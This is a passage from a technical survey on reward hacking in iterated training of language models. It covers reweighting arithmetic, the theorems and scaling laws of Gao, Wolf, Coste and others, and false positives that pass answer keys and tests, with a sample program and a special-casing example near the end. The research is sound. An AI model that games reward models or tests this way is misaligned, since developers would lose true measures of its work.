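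Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a similar case. The true reward is 0 for a good output and −1 for a bad one, but a judge gives bad outputs a score of γ > 0. The base model writes bad outputs with probability ε. They assume that training multiplies each output's probability by exp(β × score), where β is the strength of optimisation. Bad outputs then become the majority once

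β > ln((1 − ε)/ε) / γ.

With γ = 1, the required β is 4.6 when 1% of outputs are bad and 6.9 when 0.1% are, so rarity again gives little protection. It also makes the fault harder to detect, because the judge's mean squared error on the base model's outputs is ε(1 + γ)², which is only 0.04 in the 1% case. Good agreement with human raters on the starting policy's outputs is therefore weak evidence that a filter is safe to use for many rounds. Dandapanthula and colleagues recommend collecting expert labels on the kinds of output that optimisation would favour, as well as on typical ones.

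### What stops the growth of an exploit

Restarting from the base model in each round, as STaR and ReST-EM do, does not stop the growth of exploits. The kept samples come from the latest policy, so they carry the effects of all earlier selection. In round 4, 27% of the training set is exploits, whichever model the developer fine-tunes on it. If the fine-tuned model fit the data perfectly, the table would be the same. With an imperfect fit, some of the base model's behaviour survives, which slows the growth of both exploits and good outputs. Drawing the samples from the base model in every round would hold the exploit share at 4%, but the good share would also stay at 65%, because selection would not accumulate past the first round.

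Correcting the filter works much better. Suppose that after round 2 the developer improves the reward model so that it keeps 30% of exploits instead of 90%. Round 3 then gives 92% good outputs and 6% exploits, compared with 82% and 16% without the correction. The new filter still accepts many exploits, but it keeps them less often than good outputs, so the odds of exploits to good outputs are multiplied by 0.6 each round. If the developer made the same correction after round 6, 41% of outputs would be exploits after round 7.

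The developer can also mix reference data, which did not come from the current policy, into each training set. If η is the fraction of kept samples and p_ref is the distribution of the reference data, the update becomes

p_{t+1}(y) = (1 − η)·p_ref(y) + η·p_t(y)·a(y)/A_t.

The choice of reference data strongly affects the result. With η = 0.5 and reference samples from the starting policy, the good share peaks at 53% after round 3, and the policy eventually settles at 39% ordinary outputs, 32% good ones and 29% exploits. The mixing stops exploits from taking over, but the final policy is hardly better than the starting one and has 29 times as many exploits.

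If the reference data consists entirely of good human-written outputs, the exploit share shrinks toward zero at η = 0.5. Once nearly all outputs are good, the acceptance rate is about 50%, so each round multiplies the exploit share by η × 0.9/0.5. This factor is below 1 when good reference data makes up more than about 44% of the training set. A smaller share would slow the spread of exploits but not eliminate them.

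### Random and systematic errors

Random errors are much less dangerous than systematic ones because they weaken selection without changing its direction. Suppose the filter in the worked example decides a fifth of all cases by tossing a coin. Its chances of keeping ordinary outputs, good outputs and exploits become 18%, 50% and 82%, which are closer together but in the same order. The ordinary outputs disappear more slowly, and the odds of exploits to good outputs grow by a factor of 1.64 per round instead of 1.8.

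If the original filter had correctly rejected 90% of exploits, the coin tosses would raise the share it keeps from 10% to 18%. Exploits would still become rarer relative to good outputs in every round. They can become more common relative to good outputs only if the filter keeps them at a higher rate on average.

A general formula covers both kinds of error. Let g(y) be the true quality of an output. One round of reweighting changes its average by

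E_{t+1}[g] − E_t[g] = Cov_t(g, a) / A_t,

where Cov_t is the covariance over the current policy's outputs. True quality rises if better outputs are more likely to pass and falls if they are less likely to. In the worked example, let g be 1 for a good output and 0 for anything else. The covariance is positive in the first two rounds and negative from the third, although the filter never changes. While the policy writes many ordinary outputs, being good is the main thing that helps an output pass. Once these are gone, the filter's main effect is to prefer exploits. A developer therefore cannot validate a filter once, on the first policy's outputs, and rely on the result in later rounds.

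Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, study a related case in which some of the people who select outputs are malicious. A fraction 1 − φ of the selections follow the true reward r, and a fraction φ follow another reward, s. With very many candidates per selection, their update implies that the average of e^r changes in each round by

(1 − φ)·Var(e^r)/E[e^r] + φ·Cov(e^r, e^s)/E[e^s].

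If the second group chooses at random, s is constant and the covariance is zero. The true reward still rises, but more slowly. If s tends to be high where r is low, the second term is negative and can outweigh the first. Wei and Zhang conclude that adding real data alone does not guarantee a defence against such selection. Their proof does not depend on anyone's motives, so it also applies to a reward model that follows human preferences in most cases and a misleading cue in the rest.

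Random labelling errors can become systematic once a reward model is trained on them and held fixed. For example, a few mislabelled comparisons may give the model a slight preference for long answers, which it then applies in every round. Averaging repeated scores would not help, because the model gives the same text the same score each time. Fresh human labels, or a second reward model trained on different data, can help if their errors are independent of the first model's.

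### Four causes of growing error

The worked example isolates one cause, the repeated use of the same error. A developer who tracks the ratio of outputs that use a known exploit to good outputs would see it grow at a roughly constant rate.

The filter's error rate can also rise as the policy moves beyond the reward model's training data. Meta addressed this problem by collecting new comparisons for each version of Llama 2. The policy may find exploits that the starting policy almost never produced, and old exploits may become more likely to pass the filter as the policy learns to exaggerate them. A developer can test for this by having people label pairs of outputs from the starting policy and pairs from the current one. If the reward model agrees with the labels less often on the current policy's pairs, it needs new training data.

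A third problem arises when the filter learns from the policy's outputs. If a developer retrains a judge on the outputs kept in earlier rounds, treating them as examples of good work, the judge comes to prefer whatever the policy already does. Meta's reward models also trained on comparisons of the latest policy's outputs, but people decided which output was better, so the labels added outside information. A developer can detect a change in the judge's standard by rescoring a fixed set of old outputs after every round and checking whether the scores shift towards favouring the policy's current style.

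Shrinking diversity can make all of these filter errors harder to correct. If the worked example ran for 12 rounds, only 2.4% of outputs would still be good. Even a perfectly corrected filter picking the best of eight samples would then have no good output to pick 82% of the time. Chance can also remove rare types of output. A type with a 1% share has a 13% chance of not appearing in 200 samples, in which case a policy that fits those samples perfectly would never write it again. Tracking pass@k can reveal this loss of diversity early.

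### Theorems on retraining with curated data

Researchers who study these dynamics mathematically often have in mind public websites where people generate images or text and share the ones they like. The shared outputs then end up in the next model's training data. "Curated" refers to this selection. The mathematics is nearly the same for a developer's own loop.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) assume that the model writes K candidates and a user picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the candidate's reward. The next model trains on the picks. They also assume that the reward is fixed and has an upper limit, that the starting model puts some probability near this limit, and that each new model fits its data perfectly.

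They prove that the average of e^r rises in each round by at least

((K − 1)/K) · Var(e^r) / e^(r*),

where r* is the highest reward that the starting model can reach. The average converges to this maximum, and the variance of the reward falls to zero. If the starting model gives some probability to the outputs with the maximum reward, the loop converges to the starting model restricted to those outputs. Everything else disappears, including outputs that are almost as good.

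With very many candidates, one round multiplies each output's probability by e^r, up to a normalising constant. After t rounds, the policy is proportional to p₀(y)·e^(t·r(y)), where p₀ is the starting model. Ferbach and colleagues point out that this policy maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from p₀, with β = 1/t. Running more rounds therefore has the same effect as weakening the KL penalty. In a loop with no explicit penalty, the limited number of rounds restrains how far the policy moves from p₀.

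Their experiments with an image generator show how a seemingly neutral reward can have side effects. In each round, they generated 50,000 images in the style of CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes such as airplanes and cats, and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, the generator was producing almost only airplanes within ten rounds, as the theory predicts. They then used the classifier's confidence in its most likely class as the reward. This reward was not tied to a particular class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became increasingly unequal. When two-thirds of the training data was real, the proportions stayed roughly equal and the reward still rose before levelling off.

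Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a model can move when each training set includes reference data from the starting distribution. Let λ be the ratio of curated outputs to reference data. If λ < 1/(K − 1), the KL divergence from the reference distribution never exceeds

−ln(1 − λ(K − 1)).

Picking one of K candidates can make an output at most K times as common, so this growth cannot sustain itself if curated outputs make up less than 1/K of the training set. With K = 4 and 20% curated outputs, λ is 0.25 and the limit is 1.39 nats, so no output can ever become more than four times as probable as it was at the start. An exploit that begins at 1% can reach at most 4%. With K = 8, the guarantee requires that curated outputs make up less than 12.5% of the training set. The theorem does not cover a loop that trains mainly on its own outputs.

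*Faster WIND* (2024) proves a different kind of limit for a version of iterated best-of-n that continually pulls the policy back towards a reference policy. If each round adds an error of at most ξ, the errors add at most 2ξ(1 + βη)/(βη) to the final distance from the method's target, however many rounds it runs. Here β is the strength of the pull and η is the step size. With βη = 0.1, this limit is 22ξ. As β approaches zero, the limit grows without bound.

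*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies verifiers that are close to the truth but biased. In its mathematical model, the learner fits a linear regression with parameters θ, generates new data points from it, and refits on the points that a verifier accepts. The verifier accepts points within a certain tolerance of its own prediction, which uses parameters θ_c. With enough samples in each round, θ converges to θ_c, so the learner reaches the true parameters if θ_c is correct and otherwise ends up with the verifier's bias. A stricter tolerance speeds up convergence but does not change the value θ converges to.

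Early rounds can help even with a biased verifier. A learner that starts with little real data has noisy parameters, and filtering reduces the noise. If the bias is small, the estimate improves at first, then levels off or gets worse as the bias accumulates. Yi and colleagues expect this pattern to be usual in practice, because hardly any verifier is unbiased.

In their model, a yes/no filter finishes in one round only if it rejects everything that differs from the target. With a tolerance, one round does not reach the truth even if θ_c is exactly right and the sample is infinite, because the filter accepts points that are only approximately right, and these still lean towards the old learner's predictions. Each round therefore closes only part of the gap.

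Experiments by Yi and colleagues are consistent with this account. They trained an image generator on only 500 real handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the best tenth of its own outputs, as judged by a classifier trained on 60,000 real digits. On a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, the generator reached 21.2, compared with 17.6 for one trained on all 60,000. Classifiers trained on less data led to an early plateau or to worse images. Without filtering, quality collapsed. The filter passed information from the classifier's 60,000 real images to the generator, and this information contributed much to the successful run.

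A loop may also have more than one filter. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) models an owner who selects outputs for training and a public that then selects from what the trained model produces. It assumes that both have fixed preferences and that each new model fits its data perfectly. If some outputs are ideal for both, only those survive in the long run. If the two share no ideal output, the paper proves that the owner determines which outputs survive and the public can only choose among those.

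The owner's advantage depends on how the model combines the two selections. If every output has to pass two fixed filters before the next round, its chance of being kept is the product of its chances of passing each filter, so the order of the filters makes no difference. The outputs with the highest product survive, and these may be compromises that neither side ranks first. A developer who applies a helpfulness filter and then a safety filter should expect this outcome. Falahati and colleagues prove that, when the two sides disagree, no process of the kind they study can simultaneously preserve both sides' favourites, give both sides equal influence and be independent of the starting distribution.

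*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that preferences are fixed. In the paper's model, the people who choose outputs gradually come to prefer the average features of what they see. Without reference data, any single output can become a stable end point, where the generative model produces only that output and users prefer it to all others. An output that starts with a large enough advantage becomes that end point. The theorem requires one output to start with more than three-quarters of the probability, so it does not show which output would win from a more even start.

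With enough reference data, the loop has a single end point that it reaches from any starting position, so an early accident no longer determines the outcome. The end point depends on the reference data, and Wei and colleagues propose a method for choosing data that preserves diversity efficiently. The loop may need a lot of reference data, however. Their sensitivity bound guarantees a single end point only if the model's own outputs make up less than a sixth of the training data, and the limit is much lower when users choose decisively. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so a loop with less reference data could still have a single end point.

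## What experiments show when the reward model is fixed and when it is retrained

The reweighting arithmetic implies that a flawed reward model will improve a policy at first and damage it later. Measuring when the damage starts takes far more judgements of quality than researchers can afford to collect from people, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters. The GPT-3 models in the study are now obsolete, but many later experiments copy its design.

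### A fixed reward model

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which does not fine-tune the policy, and scored the results with the gold model. They set the starting policy's average gold reward to zero.

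Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the gold reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for PPO it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

In the best-of-n law, α is the initial slope of the gold reward and β determines how strongly the curve bends down. The slope at distance d is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). At twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence, the gain is back to zero. The PPO curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1.

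Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs with up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats. The formula then predicted new results well for up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats.

The law can also describe a loop with a fixed reward model, under the idealisation that k rounds of best-of-n equal one round of best-of-n^k. With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at 1.00 when d = 2, and repeated best-of-8 gives:

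| Rounds | KL from the start (nats) | d | Gold reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 5.24 | 2.29 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 7.32 | 2.71 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 9.40 | 3.07 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 11.48 | 3.39 | 0.52 |

The policy makes almost all of the possible gain in the first two rounds, then loses nearly half of it over the next four. Real fine-tuning changes the policy less in each round, so a real loop would probably need more rounds to reach the peak.

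A larger reward model has a lower β, which makes the peak in gold reward higher and moves it to a larger KL divergence. More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons didn't help, but one pass over four times as many helped substantially. The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller policy, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

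PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same reward, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead of against KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike.

They suggest that the two coefficients reflect different kinds of error. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for lucky noise, and the fraction of the proxy gain that is real is

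Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the variances are equal, half the gain is real. As in the reweighting model, random noise of this kind can slow the improvement but can't reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

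The main limitation of the design is that the gold scores come from a reward model rather than from people. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may be correlated with one another, and these curves would not show a mistake that the proxy shares with the gold model.

### Newer tests of the scaling laws

DPO trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but it shows similar overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the PPO formula fits DPO and related methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold reward. The evidence for that exact formula is weak, because a curve quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well.

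In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used newer models to study how the peak depends on the amount of preference data, a relationship for which Gao and colleagues had found no clear formula. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used each proxy to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts.

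They also derived a theoretical limit. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in gold reward cannot exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward and p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K reaches roughly log(pM), the data cannot support any further gain. The theory assumes normally distributed rewards. It explains why the gold reward stops rising, but not why it falls.

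In the experiments, the highest gold reward grew roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%. The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation between models with clean labels and log M explained 99.0%, but log M fitted slightly better with noisy labels. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse in every setting.

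Each idealised round of best-of-8 after the first adds about 2.1 nats (ln 8) to the KL divergence, so the theory suggests that the number of preference comparisons, M, would have to grow eightfold every round for log M to grow as fast. Real rounds add less, but a developer who collects the same number of new comparisons each round would still eventually have too few.

The limit assumes that developers choose which responses to compare without knowing anything about their quality. Comparisons between outputs of the improved policy don't meet this assumption, so they may be more useful than the formula implies.

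### Ensembles of reward models

Developers can also make a proxy harder to exploit by combining several reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced the rise and fall of the gold reward with open models, then tested ensembles of five reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. In some runs, they made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

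They tried three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance. The invented scores below show how these differ, with a penalty weight of 0.5:

| Output | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound answer | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Exploit that fools one model | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 4.0 | 1.24 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
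| Exploit that fools all five | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 |

The first exploit has a higher mean score than the sound answer because one very high score outweighs four low ones. The other two methods rank the exploit below the sound answer.

Coste and colleagues ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples and saw no overoptimisation when they used the ensemble's minimum reward or penalised variance across its models. Using the mean reward also avoided overoptimisation with clean labels, but not with noisy ones. Ensembles raised the final gold reward over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Most of the benefit came from the first four models.

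PPO was harder to control. Using the minimum score across the reward models or penalising the variance reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which greatly reduced performance. With clean labels, disagreement among the reward models roughly tripled as PPO optimised their mean score, which suggests that the policy was moving towards outputs that only some of them overrated.

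No way of combining the scores can reject the second exploit, because all five models overrate it. Coste and colleagues' reward models shared training data and a pretrained base, so they probably shared some errors too. In a loop that keeps the same ensemble, such an exploit would spread much as it would with one reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues also concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it (cited in Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*).

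Adversarial fine-tuning can instead make a single reward model score more cautiously. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) tested such a model in rejection sampling on a film-review dataset. The resulting policy won 36.6% to 39.2% of comparisons with human-written text, depending on n, compared with 28.4% to 34.2% for the ordinary reward model. The advantage was only 2.6 points at the largest n, 128, so these results don't suggest that caution matters more as selection becomes stronger.

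### Retraining the reward model

Larger reward models, more data and ensembles all delay overoptimisation, but a fixed reward model still has to score outputs increasingly unlike those it trained on. Newer reward models still have this weakness, and Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that performance can degrade when the subject, difficulty or even format of the reasoning changes.

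Iterated RLHF addresses this by collecting new preferences on the latest policy's outputs, retraining the reward model and optimising the policy again. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit but did not test it. They assumed that the policy covers a total distance d in k equal steps, each with a new reward model, and that α and β stay the same. The PPO law then gives

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

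Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the gold reward. Over the same total distance, using two reward models instead of one adds 0.69βd, a third adds another 0.41βd, and a fourth adds another 0.29βd. On this estimate, each retraining adds less than the one before, and none removes the loss caused by random noise in the scores.

Wolf and colleagues carried out what they describe as the first systematic study of overoptimisation in iterated RLHF. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their proxies had 70 or 160 million, and a gold reward model with 7 billion stood in for human annotators. Each iteration had three steps:

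1. The latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model marked the better one.
2. A new proxy reward model trained on these preferences, in some configurations together with earlier ones.
3. PPO optimised the policy against the proxy for 6,000 steps.

They ran four iterations and repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

Retraining made the proxy much more reliable. In the first iteration, the gold reward collapsed below zero beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive at these distances under every method of combining the preference data. The gap between proxy and gold rewards narrowed with each iteration, but for most methods the gains levelled off after about three iterations. Some overoptimisation remained after four iterations in every configuration.

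Average rewards also did not capture all of the remaining error. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, the mismatch grew again at high KL divergence in every iteration. A newly trained reward model was reliable near its training outputs but became less reliable as PPO moved the policy away from them.

#### Combining the preference data

Pooling all the preferences collected so far gave the highest gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Using only the latest preferences, or a sample of the same size drawn from all iterations, also prevented the collapse but gave less gold reward than pooling. The drawback of pooling is that the reward model in the fourth iteration trains on four times as much data as the one in the first.

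Pooling seems to help mostly because it provides more data. When Wolf and colleagues mixed old and new preferences but kept the total constant, the result was only slightly better than with new preferences alone. Collecting preferences on newer outputs also helped. The reward model trained only on the latest data was much harder to exploit than the first one, even though it was trained on no more preferences. Wolf and colleagues report no run with all 4,000 preferences collected from the original policy, which would have shown more directly how much the newer outputs contributed.

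Their results may overstate how much retraining would help a developer with plenty of data. They began with only 1,000 preferences, and Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about twice that many to do much better than chance. The threshold may differ for other models, but the first proxy was probably weak, which left retraining a lot of room to improve it.

#### Combining the reward models

Wolf and colleagues also tested whether keeping reward models from earlier iterations helped. They tried averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, taking the minimum score, and averaging the models' weights into a single model. With 70-million-parameter proxy reward models, averaging the scores or weights was not clearly better than using the latest reward model alone.

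With 160-million-parameter proxy reward models, the mean and minimum ensembles improved substantially and nearly matched pooled data by the fourth iteration. This partly answers a question Coste and colleagues left open, which is whether ensembles still help when developers retrain the reward model. They can, but at this scale they did not beat training one model on the pooled preferences. They also need more compute for each PPO step, because every reward model has to score every output.

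#### Choosing where the policy starts

The most robust choice was to restart from the original supervised policy at every iteration, so that only the reward model carried over. But each iteration then has to repeat the earlier optimisation, which limits how far the policy can improve.

Continuing training from the previous iteration's policy gave much worse results. The policy overoptimised again in the second iteration, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth.

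A compromise was to start each new policy from a weighted average of the previous policy's initial and final weights. Results improved steadily on average, particularly with the larger reward model, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover. After four iterations, this method still performed worse than full resets.

The failure to recover also undermines the formula for iterated RLHF, which assumes that each iteration continues from the last policy with the same α and β. Wolf and colleagues found that continuing from the last policy was the least reliable choice. The formula predicts diminishing returns, and their gains similarly flattened after three iterations, but those gains came mostly from runs that reset the policy.

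### Why an overoptimised policy may not recover

The reweighting model predicts better recovery. In its worked example, correcting the reward model after round 6 cuts exploits from 54% of outputs to about 13% within four rounds.

That prediction depends on unlimited samples, but a real loop can only reinforce outputs it samples. Once good outputs are rare enough, the samples contain almost none for even a perfect reward model to select.

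PPO has the same problem because it also learns from its own samples. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to recover to a loss of entropy after prolonged optimisation, which left too little variety in the samples for a better reward model to help.

A comparison within their study also suggests that the policy was the main obstacle. When they sampled preferences from all iterations and reset the policy each time, the gold reward improved at every iteration. When they used the same sampling method but continued from the last policy, the gold reward did not recover. The evidence is not conclusive, because the two sets of runs produced different outputs and therefore different preferences for training the later reward models.

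The KL penalty is unlikely to have kept the policy near its overoptimised starting point. It did discourage the policy from moving away when PPO continued from the last policy, but the coefficient was only 0.0001, so moving 200 nats would have reduced the reward by just 0.02 units.

The reweighting model also treats each type of output separately, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. With either PPO or rejection sampling, training that rewards an exploit on one prompt may damage the policy's responses to others, and a better reward model does not undo that damage by itself.

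### Can retraining reinforce an error?

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining a reward model on new preferences can reinforce its errors when the outputs being compared come from a policy that exploits those errors. They call this alignment collapse.

The policy's outputs determine what the next reward model learns, but ordinary optimisation ignores this effect. Gauthier and colleagues show that taking it into account means replacing the reward r with

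r(x,y) + ⟨g, I(x,y)⟩.

Here I(x,y) is the change in the reward model's parameters when output y gets slightly more weight in its training data, and g is the direction in which changing those parameters most increases the average score of the policy's outputs. The angle brackets denote a dot product, which measures how far the two changes align. If the reward model overrates an output, accurate feedback on it will usually lower later scores, so the second term is negative and discourages the output. Without this term, training the policy would not discourage outputs whose high scores would fall after retraining.

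The danger depends partly on the reward model's capacity. A flexible reward model can learn from accurate feedback that an exploit is bad. One that is too simple to represent true quality cannot fit all outputs well, so fitting the policy's latest outputs may make it worse at judging others. In small-scale experiments, Gauthier and colleagues found that collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple in this way. They report that adding an approximation of the missing term prevented collapse, including in tests with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

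Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that retraining usually helps, even with a small reward model. They used a gold model to judge every pair, and in their best configuration the reward model also trained on all the earlier preferences. Gauthier and colleagues analyse a reward model that trains only on the current policy's outputs. Keeping the earlier preferences should reduce the risk they describe, because the training data would still include preferences on ordinary outputs that the policy no longer produces.

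### What carries over to rejection sampling

Wolf and colleagues used PPO, so their study is only indirect evidence about a rejection-sampling loop. Their findings about the reward model are the most likely to carry over. A proxy trained on the latest policy's outputs should score them more accurately whether the scores are used for PPO or rejection sampling, and pooling preferences should remain an advantage for the same reason. Gao and colleagues found that proxy and gold rewards were related in a similar way under PPO and best-of-n, which also supports applying these findings to rejection sampling.

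The advice to reset the policy is easier to misapply. In Wolf and colleagues' study, PPO started from the original policy and trained on samples from that policy as it changed, so outputs from earlier rounds never became training targets. In STaR and ReST-EM, however, the restarted model trains on the latest policy's samples, so exploits can pass from round to round.

The closest equivalent in rejection sampling is to return to an earlier policy, draw new samples from it and select among them with the retrained reward model. Developers who have stored samples from earlier rounds can also rescore them, including those the old reward model rejected. These samples may contain good outputs that the latest policy no longer produces. Wolf and colleagues did not test either approach.

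The speed of overoptimisation may differ too. Their first reward model failed badly beyond about 200 nats, whereas one round of best-of-8 moves a policy by at most 1.2 nats. KL divergence is not comparable between the methods, so these figures don't show that rejection sampling is safe for more than a hundred rounds. But a single round probably puts less pressure on the reward model than 6,000 steps of PPO, which gives developers more chances to retrain the reward model before the policy's outputs lose their variety.

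The RAFT experiments by Dong and colleagues and by He and colleagues are direct evidence that rejection sampling overoptimises a fixed reward model. A literature search found no experiment that ran several rounds of rejection sampling with a retrained reward model and tracked a gold reward. Meta's work on Llama 2 does not fill this gap, because it had no run with a fixed reward model for comparison.

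Iterative DPO resembles rejection sampling more closely than PPO does. In each round, the policy writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and DPO trains the policy to prefer the best response to the worst. The reward model often stays fixed. For example, the algorithm in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) obtains one reward function at the start and uses it in every round.

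In *Sail into the Headwind* (2024), gains from iterative DPO flattened by the third round. The win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 23.0% to 31.6% in the first round, 37.8% in the second and 38.8% in the third. A variant called XPO peaked at 36.3% in the second round and fell slightly to 35.7% in the third. The paper's own method, which aims to resist reward hacking, still rose from 39.8% to 42.1% in the third round.

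These figures are weak evidence about overoptimisation. A benchmark win rate is not a gold reward, and the experiment does not show whether DPO's gains flattened because the policy was exploiting errors or because it had little left to learn. The small fall for XPO may also be noise.

Iterative DPO may also have trouble recovering from errors. DPO measures changes relative to a reference policy, and iterative versions typically use each round's policy as the reference for the next. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) argues that any bias learned from noisy preferences then becomes part of the next round's objective and may grow. A fixed reference would keep pulling the policy towards its original behaviour.

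## Errors that pass answer keys and tests

Answer keys and test suites are still proxies, though they seem safer than a reward model because they can't score an answer higher for being long or confident. An answer key checks only the final answer, so it can pass unsound reasoning, and a test suite runs a program on only a few inputs, so it can pass a program that doesn't do the intended task. An output that passes despite such a fault is a false positive. The pencil solution is an example, because its two errors cancel.

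### Two examples

In one CommonsenseQA question, a squirrel has run up to its home, and the model must say what a small dog is likely to be barking up. In an example from Zelikman and colleagues, the model wrote that the answer must be a place where a small dog would bark, added that squirrels are not small dogs, and concluded "tree". The filter keeps this text because the answer is correct, even though nothing in the reasoning supports it.

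For code, suppose the task is to return the smallest of three numbers. The tests expect 0 for the inputs (10, 20, 0) and 15 for (19, 15, 18). This program passes both:

```
def min_of_three(x, y, z):
    return min(y, z)
```

It ignores x, which is never the smallest number in the tests. Given (1, 5, 9), it returns 5.

The tests may also be wrong. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an example in which one test expects 20 as the minimum of 10, 20 and 0. Every correct program fails that test. A program can pass only by special-casing, or checking for those exact inputs and returning 20.

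### How often a guess passes

A developer can estimate the share of lucky guesses from a model's accuracy. Suppose the model either reasons soundly to the correct answer or guesses, and a guess passes with probability c. If its overall accuracy is A, the share of its correct answers that are lucky guesses is

c(1 − A) / (A(1 − c)).

On CommonsenseQA, Zelikman and colleagues note that simple heuristics, such as choosing the option closest in meaning to the question, reach about 30% without any reasoning. At GPT-J's accuracy before and after STaR, the formula gives these estimates:

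| Chance of passing without reasoning | Lucky share at 36.6% accuracy | Lucky share at 72.5% accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (open-ended number) | 2% | 0.4% |
| 20% (random choice of five) | 43% | 9% |
| 30% (simple heuristic) | 74% | 16% |

On these assumptions, lucky guesses may have made up around half of the unaided rationales in STaR's first training set. Their share falls as the model improves, so a loop can start with many false positives and still make progress.

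Drawing more samples makes guessing a bigger problem. A policy that only guesses among five options has a 99.9% chance of passing at least once in 32 attempts, so nearly every question enters the training set, whether or not the policy can solve it. A developer could shuffle the options and require three correct answers in a row, which a random guesser achieves 0.8% of the time. This wouldn't catch a flawed heuristic that picks the correct option each time.

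### What audits find

Zelikman and colleagues listed the faults they found in rationales with correct answers. Often, the rationale restated the question and asserted that the chosen option fitted, without explaining why. Some rationales assumed their conclusion. When asked what happened to a singer whose foot caught on a wire, the model began by saying the answer must be something that would cause the singer to stumble. Others treated a name in the question as a person the model knew, as in "James would feel exhilaration from heights". A few gave no argument at all. The list has no counts, so it doesn't show how common each fault was.

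Stronger models make similar mistakes in mathematics. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) classifies false positives from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In one type, the error doesn't affect the answer, as when the model calculates x = −5 instead of 5 but the question asks only for |x|. In another, called a "miracle step", the model jumps from confused working to the right value without deriving it. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) quotes a solution that reaches the right answer despite calculating ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as 3.318, when the sum is about 3.847. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), human annotators checked solutions to olympiad problems step by step and found that most of the flawed reasoning involved logical fallacies or guessing.

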